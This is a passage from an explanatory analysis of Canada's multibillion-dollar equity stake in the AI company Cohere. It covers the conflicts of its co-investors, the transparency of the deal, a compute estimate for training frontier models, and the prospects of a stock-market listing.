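However, all three private investors named in the prime minister's announcement could profit from Cohere even if its shares did badly. Nvidia makes the chips that most of Cohere's customers use, Bell resells Cohere's tools, and Schwarz owns the cloud provider that will supply Cohere with computing capacity. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence that C$35.7 billion is a fair price than investment from purely financial funds would be. Inovia Capital, which also invested, better supports the government's case.

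Another objection is the size of the investment, which Scott reports is probably the largest federal equity investment ever made in a single private technology company. It is three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which has a similar purpose, and nearly equal to what the government recently promised all of Canadian venture capital. With C$1.6 billion, a fund could invest C$16 million in each of 100 companies and do well even if most of them failed.

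But none of those 100 companies could train a large language model with C$16 million. Whether the investment is too big depends on what Canada wants. Spreading the money is safer if the goal is a healthy technology industry, but if Canada wants a domestic developer of large models, it has very few companies to choose from, and a small investment might achieve nothing.

Whether Cohere needed public money also matters. If private investors would have provided the same amount on the same terms, Ottawa gained its five commitments and a possible profit but did little to help Cohere grow. If not, the investment is harder to call commercial. Both could be partly true, because private investors may have been willing to pay more once they knew the government was joining. McLauchlan notes that The Globe and Mail reported in September that Cohere was seeking US$2 billion to US$3 billion from Ottawa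 and existing backers. The target later rose to US$5 billion.

Some confidentiality is normal in private finance, especially while a round is still open, and publishing the share price for each stage could weaken Cohere in talks with other investors. But that doesn't explain why the public can't see the yearly targets for jobs and computing. The government says staged payments will hold Cohere accountable, but voters can't tell whether Cohere has earned a payment without knowing what it had to do.

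The stake also makes Ottawa both a part-owner and a customer of Cohere, and those roles can conflict. Ottawa bought North without a competition, so if the departments renew their contracts in March 2027, critics may suspect that officials are protecting an investment. Publishing how often employees use North and comparing it with Microsoft Copilot on the same tasks would help address that suspicion.

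Other companies may soon benefit from the same policy. Solomon told BetaKit that the Cohere investment won't be a one-off, according to Scott.

### "Frontier fatalism" and larger models

Alongside the funding announcement, Cohere's three founders published an essay about who gets to build frontier AI, the most advanced models. The Next Web used the phrase "frontier fatalism" in its headline for Dina's article. The phrase presumably refers to the belief that only a few giant companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can build such models, so everyone else should give up and rent them.

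Gomez had made a related argument in June, telling Fortune (2026) that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a handful of foreign providers and build systems they can control. The article also includes the fatalists' best evidence, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power. Carney complained on the day of the investment that very few companies and countries control the most powerful systems.

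Building frontier models is a change of emphasis for Cohere. In August 2025, it was promoting secure business tools and said it was not pursuing artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Its main technical claim for Command A and Command A+ was that they needed few GPUs. According to 凤凰网, its plans now include training a new generation of frontier models, making acquisitions and launching Cohere Cyber.

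If Cohere spent a tenth of the C$1.7 billion for computing in Canada on the final training of one model, it could roughly fund a run of nearly 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The C$1.7 billion is worth about US$1.2 billion, so a tenth is US$120 million, enough to rent H100s for 40 million GPU-hours at US$3 an hour. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of this. The total is therefore 40 million hours × 3,600 seconds an hour × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

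Assuming Cohere trained Command A+ on 20 trillion tokens, it used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the new model would use about 19 times as many. Cohere would also have to pay for failed experiments, data and researchers, but it could afford a much larger model than Command A+ without spending most of the C$7 billion on it.

Training such a model would take almost six times the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the model would bring new duties in Europe. Cohere's release rule would be a poor guide for such a large jump in ability, because it compares each model's safety with that of earlier ones.

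A larger model could also be difficult for Cohere's customers to run. A trillion weights at 4 bits each need at least 500 gigabytes of memory, which requires eight H100s instead of two. Cohere could get around this by training a large model and then training a smaller one on its answers. The small model would still fit on a customer's two GPUs, and Cohere could offer the large one through Model Vault to customers that don't mind having their data processed elsewhere.

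Cohere probably needs better training methods and data as well as more money and GPUs. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores well above Command A+ on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with about an eighth as many weights. This supports the case against fatalism, because it shows that a good model doesn't have to be enormous, but it also means that Command A+'s size doesn't explain its low score. The new money can help Cohere hire people who know how to produce better methods and data.

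The founders can be right even if Cohere doesn't match the largest developers. A model that is a year behind the best one could serve a ministry well if it runs on the ministry's own machines and handles most office work. It is harder for Cohere to explain why the ministry wouldn't choose a better open-weight model from another developer. If Cohere's next models don't give ministries a reason to choose them, raising C$7 billion will have shown that a Canadian company can afford to compete without showing that it can catch up.

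### Talk of a stock-market listing

Gomez said in 2025 that Cohere could go public "soon". In November 2026, he told the Wall Street Journal that the timing was still uncertain (Rieger, 2026, *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?*). Chadwick, who joined Cohere as chief financial officer in August 2025, had a leading role in Uber's listing and so knows how to prepare one.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq that month, and the company ended the first day worth nearly US$1.3 trillion, about 50 times Cohere's target valuation. Gomez congratulated Anthropic and wrote that a successful listing is "good for everyone", but hoped the company would support a healthy community of competitors.

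Anthropic's success doesn't make a Cohere listing urgent. Technology shares fell sharply the next day, and Rieger points out that Cohere has new government money and seems to be concentrating on buying companies. With up to US$5 billion coming from the whole round, Cohere can wait for better market conditions and try to show another year or two of growth before listing.

A listing would resolve many open questions about Cohere's finances. The company would have to publish audited revenue and losses, and probably name or describe any customer that accounts for a large part of its sales. It would also have to explain any special rights the Canadian government holds.

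The choice of exchange would matter to customers who buy from Cohere because it isn't American. A New York listing would put the company under American securities rules and strengthen the case that American courts have authority over it. A Toronto listing would avoid most of that, but Toronto has fewer large technology investors. Foreign funds could buy the shares on either exchange, so Cohere could keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters while most of its owners were abroad.
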